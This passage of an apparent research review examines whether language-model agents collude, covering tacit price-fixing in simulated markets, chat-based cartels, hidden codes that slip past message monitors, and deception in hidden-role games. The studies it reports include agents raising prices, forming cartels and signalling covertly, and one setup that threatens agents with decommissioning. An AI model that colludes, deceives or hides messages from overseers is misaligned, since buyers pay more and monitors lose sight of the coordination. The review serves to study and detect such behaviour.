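The best evidence against the objection comes from Keppo and colleagues, who used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. As a lone seller, the model came within 1% of the most profitable price without knowing the demand formula, though it needed 224 rounds. The researchers then ran two-seller markets and varied the agents' patience by changing the discount factor in their instructions. Pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Pairs with a discount factor of 0, which made only the current round count, settled at 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price.

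Prices rose only when the agents had a reason to care about the future, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The patient and impatient pairs used the same model and had the same information, so if poor search had kept the patient sellers' prices high, it should have kept the impatient sellers' prices high too.

Keppo and colleagues also compared patient and impatient pairs of GPT-5-mini agents, with five runs per condition. Patient pairs charged 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price, and the demand formula implies a profit index of only about 0.14 for them. Impatient pairs charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned about a tenth of what competing sellers should earn. Patient pairs charged more than impatient ones, as expected, but neither group charged the price that would have served it best. The impatient agents may have priced near cost because they relied on the textbook case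 of identical products, in which competition drives the price down to cost.

Both explanations seem partly right, in proportions that depend on the model. Poor search accounts for the markets stuck at 3.00 and probably for much of the GPT drift. It doesn't easily explain why the DeepSeek-R1 sellers competed so accurately when they had no future to consider.

### What happens after a price cut

The clearest test for punishment is to force one seller to cut its price and see how the others respond. Studies of language-model sellers have instead mostly analysed price changes that occurred in normal play.

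Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on the previous round:

pᵢ(t) = αᵢ + γ pᵢ(t − 1) + δ pⱼ(t − 1) + error

In this equation, pᵢ is the agent's own price, pⱼ is its rival's price, and αᵢ accounts for each agent's usual price level in a run. (This δ is not the discount factor.) A positive δ means the agent tends to lower its price after its rival does, and a positive γ means the response fades gradually. For the profit prompt, Garra reports estimates of γ = 0.484 and δ = 0.103. For the undercutting prompt, δ was only 0.022.

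Fish and colleagues take this pattern to be consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is small. With the profit prompt, if one seller cuts its price by 10 cents, the other cuts by about 1 cent in the next round, and eventually by about 2 cents if the first seller stays at the lower price. A response that weak would not deter a seller who knew about it. If both sellers were charging the joint-monopoly price of 1.93 and one cut to 1.66 for good, its profit would rise at once from 0.34 to 0.41 and would still be about 0.39 after the rival had fully responded.

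The estimate averages over many everyday price changes, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction. The agents may also have expected more retaliation than their rivals would have carried out. The implants fit this second possibility, since a written warning about price wars raised prices without any price war taking place.

Garra's DeepSeek agents followed each other more fully but slowly. He estimated that an agent given the profit prompt would eventually match about 95% of a lasting price change by its rival, and would take around eight rounds to make half of that adjustment. An agent that always follows its rival can discourage undercutting without intending to punish anyone, much as a shop's promise to match prices does. But Garra found a stronger immediate response with the undercutting prompt, where prices were lower, while Fish and colleagues had found the opposite.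 The strength of the agents' reactions to each other alone therefore does not explain why the profit prompt leads to higher prices.

Lee measured how often sellers cut their price in the round after a rival first moved at least a cent below them. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini sellers did so 51% of the time, Claude sellers 54% and DeepSeek sellers 63%. After round 30, the figures were 22%, 18% and 31%. By then the Gemini and Claude sellers had almost stopped changing their prices for any reason. Many of the later undercuts must have been tiny, because Gemini sellers were within two cents of the rival in the next round after 48% of them, even though they had cut their own price after only 22%.

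High prices in Lee's settled markets therefore seem to persist more because of inertia than because of punishment. A seller that undercut its rivals could take their customers, since the rivals seldom respond, but buyers benefit only if some seller tries it.

### When the sellers differ

Competing companies will often use different models, instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues studied these differences one at a time in two-seller markets, with ten runs for each. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the average markup over the competitive price from 22% to 10%. When one seller could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own, the markup was 7%. The better-informed seller learned that its rival always charged about 1.60 and settled on a price five cents lower.

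A 10% markup with an impatient rival may arise without collusion, because prices can rise when one seller leads and the other finds it profitable to follow part of the way. Under the demand formula, if the rival always picks the most profitable immediate reply, a patient seller does best to charge about 1.64, and the rival then charges about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

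Pairing models of different capability barely lowered prices. A model with 32 billion parameters and a related one with 14 billion settled 21% above the competitive price, almost as high as two copies of the larger model, though they took more than twice as long. But no stable high price emerged when a language model faced Q-learning, the trial-and-error algorithm that Calvano and colleagues had studied. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the algorithm had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning.

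Lee mixed his four models in seven ways. Six of the mixes had two sellers running each of two models, and the seventh had one seller running each of the four. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the unmixed markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
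| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

The average across all mixed markets was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the unmixed ones, and the difference is not statistically significant. Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices. In every run, every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before mostly settling, so markets that started higher tended to settle higher. GPT sellers kept changing their prices throughout, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

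The explanation is plausible, but the effects of particular pairings are uncertain. After Lee corrected for making seven comparisons, none of them was significant on his main test, and only the market with all four models was significant on a second test. The effect of pairing Gemini with GPT reversed direction between the first ten runs and the last ten.

When one seller raised the price, another usually profited from it. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek earned the most across all the two-model markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When all four models shared one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

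Economists know this pattern from price leadership among human firms, where the leader keeps the price up and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less. This makes blame hard to assign, because the seller that led the price up gains relatively little, and the one that gains most may never have raised its price. Sellers do not always keep to one role, though. In the run with unequal models that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model first held the price steady and later went five cents below the smaller one.

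### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers and concluded that collusion breaks down. Their markups overstate how far prices fall toward the competitive level, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The last two columns of the table instead use competitive and joint-monopoly prices calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

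| Patient sellers | Average price | Markup as Keppo and colleagues report it | Markup over the market's own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached exactly the joint-monopoly price for their market, 2.00, though this could be partly luck because agents might easily converge on a round number. Five sellers never settled on a price within 1,000 rounds, but at the end their prices were still well above the competitive price for five. The 15% figure is probably too low, because the researchers used the lowest of the five final prices when a market did not settle. Adding competitors beyond three does appear to weaken coordination.

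### Sellers that can talk

Tacit collusion has to work through prices alone. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when sellers can also send messages. They set up a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, sellers set asking prices, buyers made offers, and the market matched the highest offers with the lowest asking prices. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers.

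Messages made sellers ask for higher and increasingly similar prices. A separate language model that read the sellers' reasoning, but not the messages, also rated them as trying harder to coordinate. The effect on the sellers' results is less clear. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, and total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures. If the lower profit is real, sellers with messages must have lost trades by asking for too much, because they earned more per trade.

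Agrawal and colleagues take 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of 80 and the buyers' value of 100. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price in that range would let all of them trade. Calling prices above 90 supracompetitive therefore relies on a convention about how to split the gains fairly. Comparing prices in sessions with and without messages is more informative than measuring how far they are from 90.

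Pressure from a superior had a larger effect than messages. In some sessions, the researchers added a note from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission the agent if it failed to maintain healthy profit margins, and the average trade price rose to 96.3. On its own, an announcement that a regulator was monitoring the messages lowered the average to 86.2, but when the agents received both, it was 96.2. The note also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, so sellers could have held out for high prices because their owner rewarded this, whether or not they expected the other sellers to do the same.

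*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes more open agreements in a similar auction. Its agents had an optional chat channel and were told to maximise their total profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One seller proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". This explicit collusion is much easier to prove than tacit collusion, if someone can read the messages.

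### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two GPT sellers chose how much of each of two products to make. Each seller could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, without the two exchanging any messages.

It is hard to tell from the division alone whether this result harms buyers. If each firm makes what it makes best, production costs fall, and a planner who cared about buyers might recommend the same arrangement. But each product then has only one supplier, which can harm buyers by restricting output and raising the price. A test of market division therefore has to measure output and prices as well as who sells what.

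### Instructions, penalties and new competitors

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, without explaining how to avoid collusion. Pairs of patient agents cut their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost. At that price, each seller would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit. The agents evidently responded to the instruction, but they did not work out what a competing firm would charge. A company that lost most of its profit this way would soon remove the instruction, and outsiders could hardly check whether it was still there.

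Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) got a different result, according to Lee. They built on the market of Lin and colleagues and tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times each with no governance, with a prompt that prohibited collusion, and with an external enforcement mechanism. The prohibition did not reduce collusion, but enforcement did. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

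Both experiments included GPT-5-mini, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ. The conduct to avoid may be more obvious when an agent sets only a price, because it can obey a ban on collusion by charging less. An agent that has stopped making a product that earns it little may not connect that decision with the ban.

Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller market, with seven runs for each prompt. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second was a hidden system of damages. In each round, a simulated regulator set a probability of detection that rose with the average price, multiplied it by the total amount each seller had overcharged so far, and subtracted the result from the profit shown to that seller. The last was a third seller that picked its prices at random around 1.47.

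| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The warning helped somewhat with the profit prompt. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly higher than without the warning, though seven runs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The random seller had the largest effect. Adding it also lowers the competitive price, to 1.38, and the two language-model sellers priced below that. Some of the fall comes from ordinary competition with an extra seller, so Garra's results do not show how much came from disrupting coordination.

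The hidden damages provide evidence about how the agents search for prices, as well as about regulation. Garra did not tell the agents about the damages, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The agents saw only that high prices brought less profit than before, and they charged less. Sellers that had settled on a price without looking at the results would not have reacted this way.

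A real authority would find the scheme much harder to run. Garra calculated the overcharge from the competitive price, which he knew because he had written the simulation's demand formula. An authority would have to estimate that price from market data, which might contain few examples of competition if the sellers had kept prices high for years.

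## How are covert signalling and coordinated deception tested?

In covert signalling, an agent passes information to a partner through messages or actions whose meaning outsiders do not recognise. Motwani and colleagues (2024) began this line of evaluation with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, which examined whether language-model agents able to hide information in ordinary text could collude undetected.

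### Signalling, listening and privacy

Suppose the agents of two rival sellers, A and B, exchange remarks about the market, and an investigator suspects that A's remarks covertly tell B when A is short of stock. If so, A's remarks must depend on its stock, which only A can see. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call this positive signalling. B must also act differently because of the remarks, which they call positive listening. For the signalling to be covert, a customer or regulator who reads the same remarks must not be able to tell from them when A is short of stock.

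Signalling can occur without listening, because a receiver may ignore a message however informative it is, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. Lowe and colleagues observed signalling without listening in experiments with agents playing simple games, and concluded that such agents were not communicating to raise their rewards.

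Records of past behaviour are poor evidence of whether one agent responds to another's messages. If demand drops, A may mention a quiet morning and B may cut its price even though it ignored the message. An investigator can test for this by changing only the message and checking whether B's action changes. Lowe and colleagues advise against blanking the message, because a receiver may behave oddly when its input is unlike what it normally gets.

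### The partner-outsider test

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds a second listener to this intervention. If a message's wording carries a private code, changing the wording while keeping the meaning should affect a partner who knows the code but not a listener who doesn't.

The test uses a smaller version of the metals market that Agrawal and colleagues built. Three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek V4 Flash, trade for ten simulated hours, and each seller can send the other sellers one message per hour. In most of the markets, two of the sellers, A and B, have a private agreement and a bonus that depends on their combined profit. In some of these markets, they also have a code for telling B whether to hold or lower its asking price. A script writes A's messages and randomly varies the feature that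 carries the code, independently of the messages' content.

The test uses the records of finished markets. It takes the prompt that B received in a given hour and asks the model for five new replies. It then replaces A's latest message with a paraphrase, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and asks for five more. Each reply counts as lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing B's asking price. The difference between two sets of replies is their total variation distance:

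TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that take action a under the two wordings, and the sum runs over the four actions. Suppose B replies five times to each wording. If it holds its price in four replies to the original and one reply to the paraphrase, and lowers it in the rest, the distance is 0.6. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets of replies to 1 for sets with no action in common. Two sets of five replies will usually differ a little by chance, so Denamganaï estimates this difference from a second set of replies to the original message and subtracts it.

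The outsider is a fresh copy of B's model that takes B's place. It has B's role and the public history of the market, but not B's private instructions or notes. The final score is B's distance minus the outsider's distance, averaged over 40 sampled hours per condition.

The table shows the scores next to the verdicts of an ordinary monitor, a language model that read only the messages and judged whether the market contained collusion. The last two rows come from the same ten markets, so they have the same monitor verdicts.

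| What A and B had | Partner-outsider score (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, A states its plan openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
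| Code, and A's stated plan agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, and A's stated plan contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The score separated markets with a code from those without one. In the first experiment, all markets had the joint bonus, but only some had the code. Paraphrasing a coded message changed the response of B, the partner, by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000, so the whole difference came from B.

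A score near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored every message. Denamganaï checked this in the markets where A stated its plan, by comparing the outsider's replies to the actual message with its average reply to other messages A might have sent. The outsider responded to what A said, but only slightly (0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.10). This weak response is hard to interpret in a market, because a seller may understand a competitor's message but not believe it.

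### When nobody acts on a suspicious message

The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without an agreement, and it flagged fewer markets when A and B used the code alone. The other sellers had talked openly about price floors. Denamganaï treats the markets without an agreement as free of collusion because nobody had told the sellers to collude. That label is disputable because sellers who keep prices up by discussing a floor are colluding explicitly, whatever their instructions. The study does not report the prices buyers paid, which would help settle this. The monitor never identified A and B as the colluding pair.

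A suspicious message on its own is weak evidence of collusion because collusion takes at least two agents. An odd phrase may be a coincidence or a habit, and an offer to fix prices may go unanswered. An unanswered offer is some evidence of the sender's propensity to collude, but it gives no evidence about the recipient. Showing that the recipient's behaviour changes with the message gives evidence about both agents.

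Denamganaï makes the same point about the steganographic gap, a measure that Anwar and colleagues (2026) proposed. It compares how much information a reader who knows the code can extract from a message with how much a reader who doesn't know it can extract. The gap can be large even if no partner ever uses the information.

A high partner-outsider score shows that two agents share a private channel, but it does not prove collusion either, because they might be using the channel as shorthand for arranging deliveries. An investigator would still have to find out who gained and who lost. Collusion through incentives alone does not show up in the score, as in the markets with a joint bonus and neutral messages and in the tacit price collusion described earlier.

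The evidence comes from one model in one market, with ten runs per condition. The test covers only codes that depend on wording, and it assumes that the colluders do not know about it. It also relies on paraphrases that keep the original meaning. A language model judged that at least 94% of the paraphrases kept the meaning, but the same model had written them, and in a trial it had recognised only 81% of matching pairs.

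Because the code was supplied and a script played A, the experiment does not show that agents would devise a code themselves. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, report that some pairs of recent models did develop private communication through repeated play. If the outsider runs on the same model as the partner, the two might also share a convention they picked up in training, and the score would then understate the signalling. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, found that models coordinate better with copies of themselves than with other models, which gives some reason to worry about this.

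### Numbers as messages

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, gave agents a channel but no code. Pairs of agents running on the same model played 26,880 games, using GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3, none of which is a current frontier model. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and three relatives:

- In the Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best, but only if both players cooperate.
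- In Snowdrift, each player would like the other to do the work, but both do worst if neither does it.
- In Harmony, cooperation is always the better choice.

Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew which description its partner had been given. In some games the agents exchanged messages in English before choosing. In others, each had to send a message of ten numbers, or had to output ten random numbers with no mention of a message. As controls, the researchers ran games with numbers from a random number generator and games with no messages. Agents played once or for ten rounds.

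The numbers that agents sent as messages were far from random. When agents used ordinary decimal numbers in single-round games, the five most common values made up 65% to 100% of everything sent, depending on the model and the game. Many were payoffs from the game. This regularity does not establish positive signalling, because a sender that always sent ten fives would be regular but tell its partner nothing. In 18 of 50 single-round Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s and the selfish one a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these 18 games and defected in the other nine.

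Buscemi and colleagues tested for listening by calculating the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's choice. Mutual information is zero when knowing the number doesn't help predict the choice. They ran a separate test for each combination of model, game, pair of personalities and number format, and counted how many showed a statistically significant link at the 5% level.

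| Source of the numbers | Significant links, single round | Significant links, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 57 tests, so the choices were clearly linked to the numbers agents had produced. In single-round games, it made no difference whether the agents had meant the numbers as a message.

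Buscemi and colleagues regard the single-round games as the cleanest evidence because no shared history can explain the link. But the second agent read the first agent's numbers before writing its own, and both saw the full exchange before choosing. The first agent may therefore have based its choice on its own numbers, which had also shaped the reply. The random generator's numbers could not produce this pattern. Replacing only the received message, as Denamganaï did, would show how much of the link is due to that message. The study also had no outsider, so it did not test whether the numbers were private.

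The controls also support the advice against comparing behaviour with and without a message. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated in 95% of choices with no message and with the other kinds of messages, but in only 59% when the researchers inserted random numbers. The numbers carried no information, but a researcher who compared them only with silence might have concluded that the agents were communicating.

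### Did the signals raise joint payoffs?

Buscemi and colleagues report cooperation rates, not joint payoffs, and the rates moved in different directions. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, cooperation fell from 49% without messages to 34% with numerical ones. Selfish Claude pairs in the same game cooperated 2% of the time after talking in English and 53% after exchanging numbers. Selfish DeepSeek pairs cooperated in 18% of their final-round choices with English and 96% with numbers. DeepSeek agents were inclined to cooperate anyway, so English seems to have lowered their cooperation more than numbers raised it.

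In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players try to keep their penalties low. According to the payoff tables, the two penalties add up to 2 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. The selfish Claude pairs therefore did better with numbers than with English. Their joint penalty averaged about 5.9 with English and between 3.9 and 4.8 with numbers, depending on how often both agents cooperated. For the GPT-4o pairs, the ranges for English and numbers overlap, so their joint penalty may have been higher or lower with numbers.

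In the Stag Hunt, more cooperation can lower the joint payoff. Two cooperators earn 8 between them and two defectors earn 4, but a cooperator and a defector earn only 3. Cooperation among selfish Claude pairs rose from 4% with English to 59% with numbers. Their average joint payoff was about 4 with English, and with numbers it could have been anything from 3.9 to 6.3, depending on how often the two players made the same choice.

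The study therefore does not show whether numerical signals generally help a pair. It also cannot show collusion, because nobody outside the pair could lose anything in these games.

### What hidden-role games measure

Researchers often test deception with social-deduction games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us. A few players receive a secret role that sets them against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. If the secret team has two or more members, they have to protect one another without making their alliance obvious.

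In an early study, *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), players controlled by GPT-4 killed others without being caught more often than players controlled by smaller models did, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*. *Lies We Can See* (2026) attributes the advantage of stronger models mainly to more persuasive discussion, since their other actions differed less. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a Werewolf system built on GPT-4 that won as often as human players when it had the deceptive role.

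*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that in 35 games between language models, those playing the mafia were consistently harder to detect than human mafia players. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that agents deceived mostly by being evasive and seldom by lying outright. They did so more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. The two findings are compatible, because a vague player may be hard to catch and still fail to convince anyone.

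Win rates are a crude measure of deception, since a player can also win by luck, by good moves or because its opponents reason badly. *QUACK* (2026) therefore checks what players say against the game's record of where they went and what they did. Even for the strongest of the three models it tested, 15.1% of checkable claims about locations were false and 11.5% of accusations had no support. Many of these may have been honest mistakes, so a researcher who counts false statements as lies needs to know how often the same model is wrong when it has no reason to deceive.

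Speech style raises a similar problem, because models differ in how they write and how much. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, looks for verbal habits that remain linked to the assigned roles after adjusting for the model and the length of the text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead used the internal activations of models playing Among Us to detect deception. They also ranked models on their ability to deceive and to detect deception.

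Games that assign agents a deceptive role measure how well they can deceive, but provide little evidence of how likely they are to deceive uninstructed, because playing the role well requires deception. *Four Bridges* (2026) lists several recent studies in which agents deceived one another without being told to, including a hidden-role game in which they could choose whether to defect.

### Using theory of mind to find the deceivers

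Theory of mind can help a deceiver's intended victims as well as the deceiver. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to identify two allied deceivers in a simplified version of Avalon. Three good and two evil players send teams on quests. Only the evil players know who is on which side, and either can secretly make a quest fail when on the team. After each quest the players discuss it, and one good player, the investigator, names its suspects.

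The investigator considers how each player's conduct would look if that player were good and if they were evil. It then rates its suspicion and records what it thinks the player believes. For players it strongly suspects, it also asks what they want others to believe, and why. In one game, a player deflects an accusation after a failed quest, and the investigator infers that the player hopes uncertainty will delay a verdict.

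Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 225 games with worked examples of this reasoning, and tested it on 25 others. A game counted as solved if the detector named both evil players and nobody else. The investigator chooses from four players, so random guessing would solve about four games. The untrained model solved 6 or 12, depending on its prompt, and the best trained version solved 18. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12.

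The trained detector had an advantage in this comparison because its test games came from the same source as its training games, while the larger models had no such practice. Its lead of two games out of 25 is also small. In games between humans, which were a harder test, the detector was better at picking out the evil players round by round after training than before. Its final verdict was right in 7 of 20 games, up from 4, but the untrained model got 8 with a different prompt.

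The results support using this kind of reasoning for defence, but they do not show how much theory of mind contributed. Every trained version learned to reason about beliefs, so part of the gain over the untrained model might come from familiarity with the game. The training material is also dual-use. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate its deceptive moves, although none of the worked reasoning takes a deceiver's point of view.

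*AVCORP* is a better test of detecting a coalition than of forming one. In nearly all the games, one language model wrote the whole round's discussion from a list of assigned tactics, so the two evil players were not separate agents working out a joint story. To measure coordinated deception directly, researchers could let two agents play the evil roles, change what one of them says, and see whether the other adjusts its story. Comparing the investigator's suspicion ratings before and after would show whether the joint story changed what an outsider believed.

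## What does a high score on these skills show about the capacity to collude?

Suppose an agent answers 95% of the questions on a theory-of-mind test correctly, and its developer worries that two copies of it could rig bids. The score justifies that worry only if it reflects a real skill, the agent uses that skill when it deals with others, two such agents can coordinate, and their coordination harms someone else. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

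### Do theory-of-mind tests measure theory of mind?

Many of the tests derive from a story that Wimmer and Perner told to children in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Wimmer and Perner asked the children where Maxi would look for it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

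A language model may have read this story, with the answer, during training, so Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new ones. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. But Ullman found that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often did not account for this in its answers about what the person believes.

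More recently, Pi and colleagues (2025), whose results Keller and Eisenmann also describe, traced many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. Many of these errors disappeared when the researchers explained what a transparent bag implies. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) identifies a different weakness. To answer a question about Maxi, a model has to parse the story, keep track of where the chocolate is, and work out what Maxi believes. When a separate program did the first two, scores rose substantially. Large errors should have remained if belief reasoning had been the main difficulty, so some of these benchmarks may mostly test parsing and record-keeping.

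De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, cope consistently better with changes to the wording or the task. They attribute the gain to a more reliable search for the right answer, and doubt that the models have acquired a new form of theory of mind. But Gong and colleagues (2026), as summarised by van Duijn and colleagues, found that accuracy tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. The findings are compatible because the first compares types of model and the second compares lengths of reasoning. Together, they mean that a score obtained at one reasoning setting may not hold at another.

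For collusion, what a test measures may matter more than the name of the skill. A seller policing a price-fixing ring has to remember who cut a price, when, and which rivals could have seen it, so a high score that came mostly from good record-keeping would still be relevant. Conversely, an agent that fails the transparent-bag story because it lacks physical knowledge could still predict a rival's price from a table of past prices.

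### What a contest score can hide

Melting Pot, a suite of simulated two-dimensional worlds, scores agents on what they do among other agents rather than on their answers to questions about stories. It places the agents under test with a background population of pre-programmed agents. A contest built on it attracted 23 teams, whose entries were game-playing policies, either learned or written by hand, and not language models. In the final phase, the organisers ran each entry in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

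Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer from the results which social abilities each entry had. The organisers had already marked each scenario for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven, after dropping duplicates and any demand that did not go with lower scores. For each entry they then estimated an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a base chance ρ, which applies where a demand is absent. If dᵢⱼ is 1 when scenario i makes demand j and 0 when it doesn't, the entry's chance of coping with that part of the scenario is

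λᵢⱼ = (1 − dᵢⱼ)ρ + dᵢⱼθⱼ

The expected score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the seven λ values, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

One of Team 1's entries, for example, had a base chance of 0.82 and abilities of 0.42 for reciprocity and 0.98 for joining a group as a visitor. Its expected score is about 0.26 in a scenario with none of the seven demands. That falls to 0.13 if the scenario demands reciprocity and rises to 0.31 if it demands visiting.

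The profiles predicted scores about as well as an ordinary linear regression and slightly less well than two machine-learning models whose predictions come without explanations. For several entries, none of the methods predicted well. Tešić and colleagues divided each scenario's results into blocks of five episodes and held back a fifth of all the blocks. This made the test fairly easy, because a profile mostly had to predict new runs of scenarios it already covered. Predicting from such a profile whether an agent would join a bid-rigging ring would be much harder.

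Higher-scoring entries did not reliably have stronger social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions and behaving well towards newcomers. The high scorers stood out in their base chance, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that made none of these demands. Small differences in base chance produce larger differences in expected score, because the formula multiplies the base chance by itself repeatedly. In a scenario without these demands, an entry with a base chance of 0.85 has an expected score of 0.33, compared with 0.15 for an entry at 0.76. The organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular worlds.

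Teaching and sanctioning appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so we cannot use the contest results to distinguish an entry that teaches others from one that punishes them. This also limits what the results show about collusion, because punishment is the ability a price-fixing ring most needs.

### Knowing and doing

An agent may have a skill and not use it. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that prediction. For example, a person who notices that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will start playing paper, but a model may correctly predict rock and still play scissors.

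Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could predict another player's behaviour without acting on the prediction. In the game they used, two players each want to make the same choice as the other but disagree about which. Human players typically take turns getting their way. GPT-4 could predict this alternating pattern when asked, but chose its own preferred option in every round. Contractors in a bid-rigging ring also have to take turns, and on this evidence GPT-4 would have been bad at it. However, its coordination improved significantly when a prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The gap between predicting and acting is therefore a weak safeguard against collusion, because adding a sentence to the prompt can narrow it.

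Reasoning models may not have closed this gap. They were more robust in the question-and-answer tests of de Haan and colleagues, but in Decrypto, an interactive word-guessing game, they did worse than older models that do not reason at length. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews other interactive tests in which agents often failed to work out whether and how to use theory of mind without a structured aid.

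### Helping when it costs nothing

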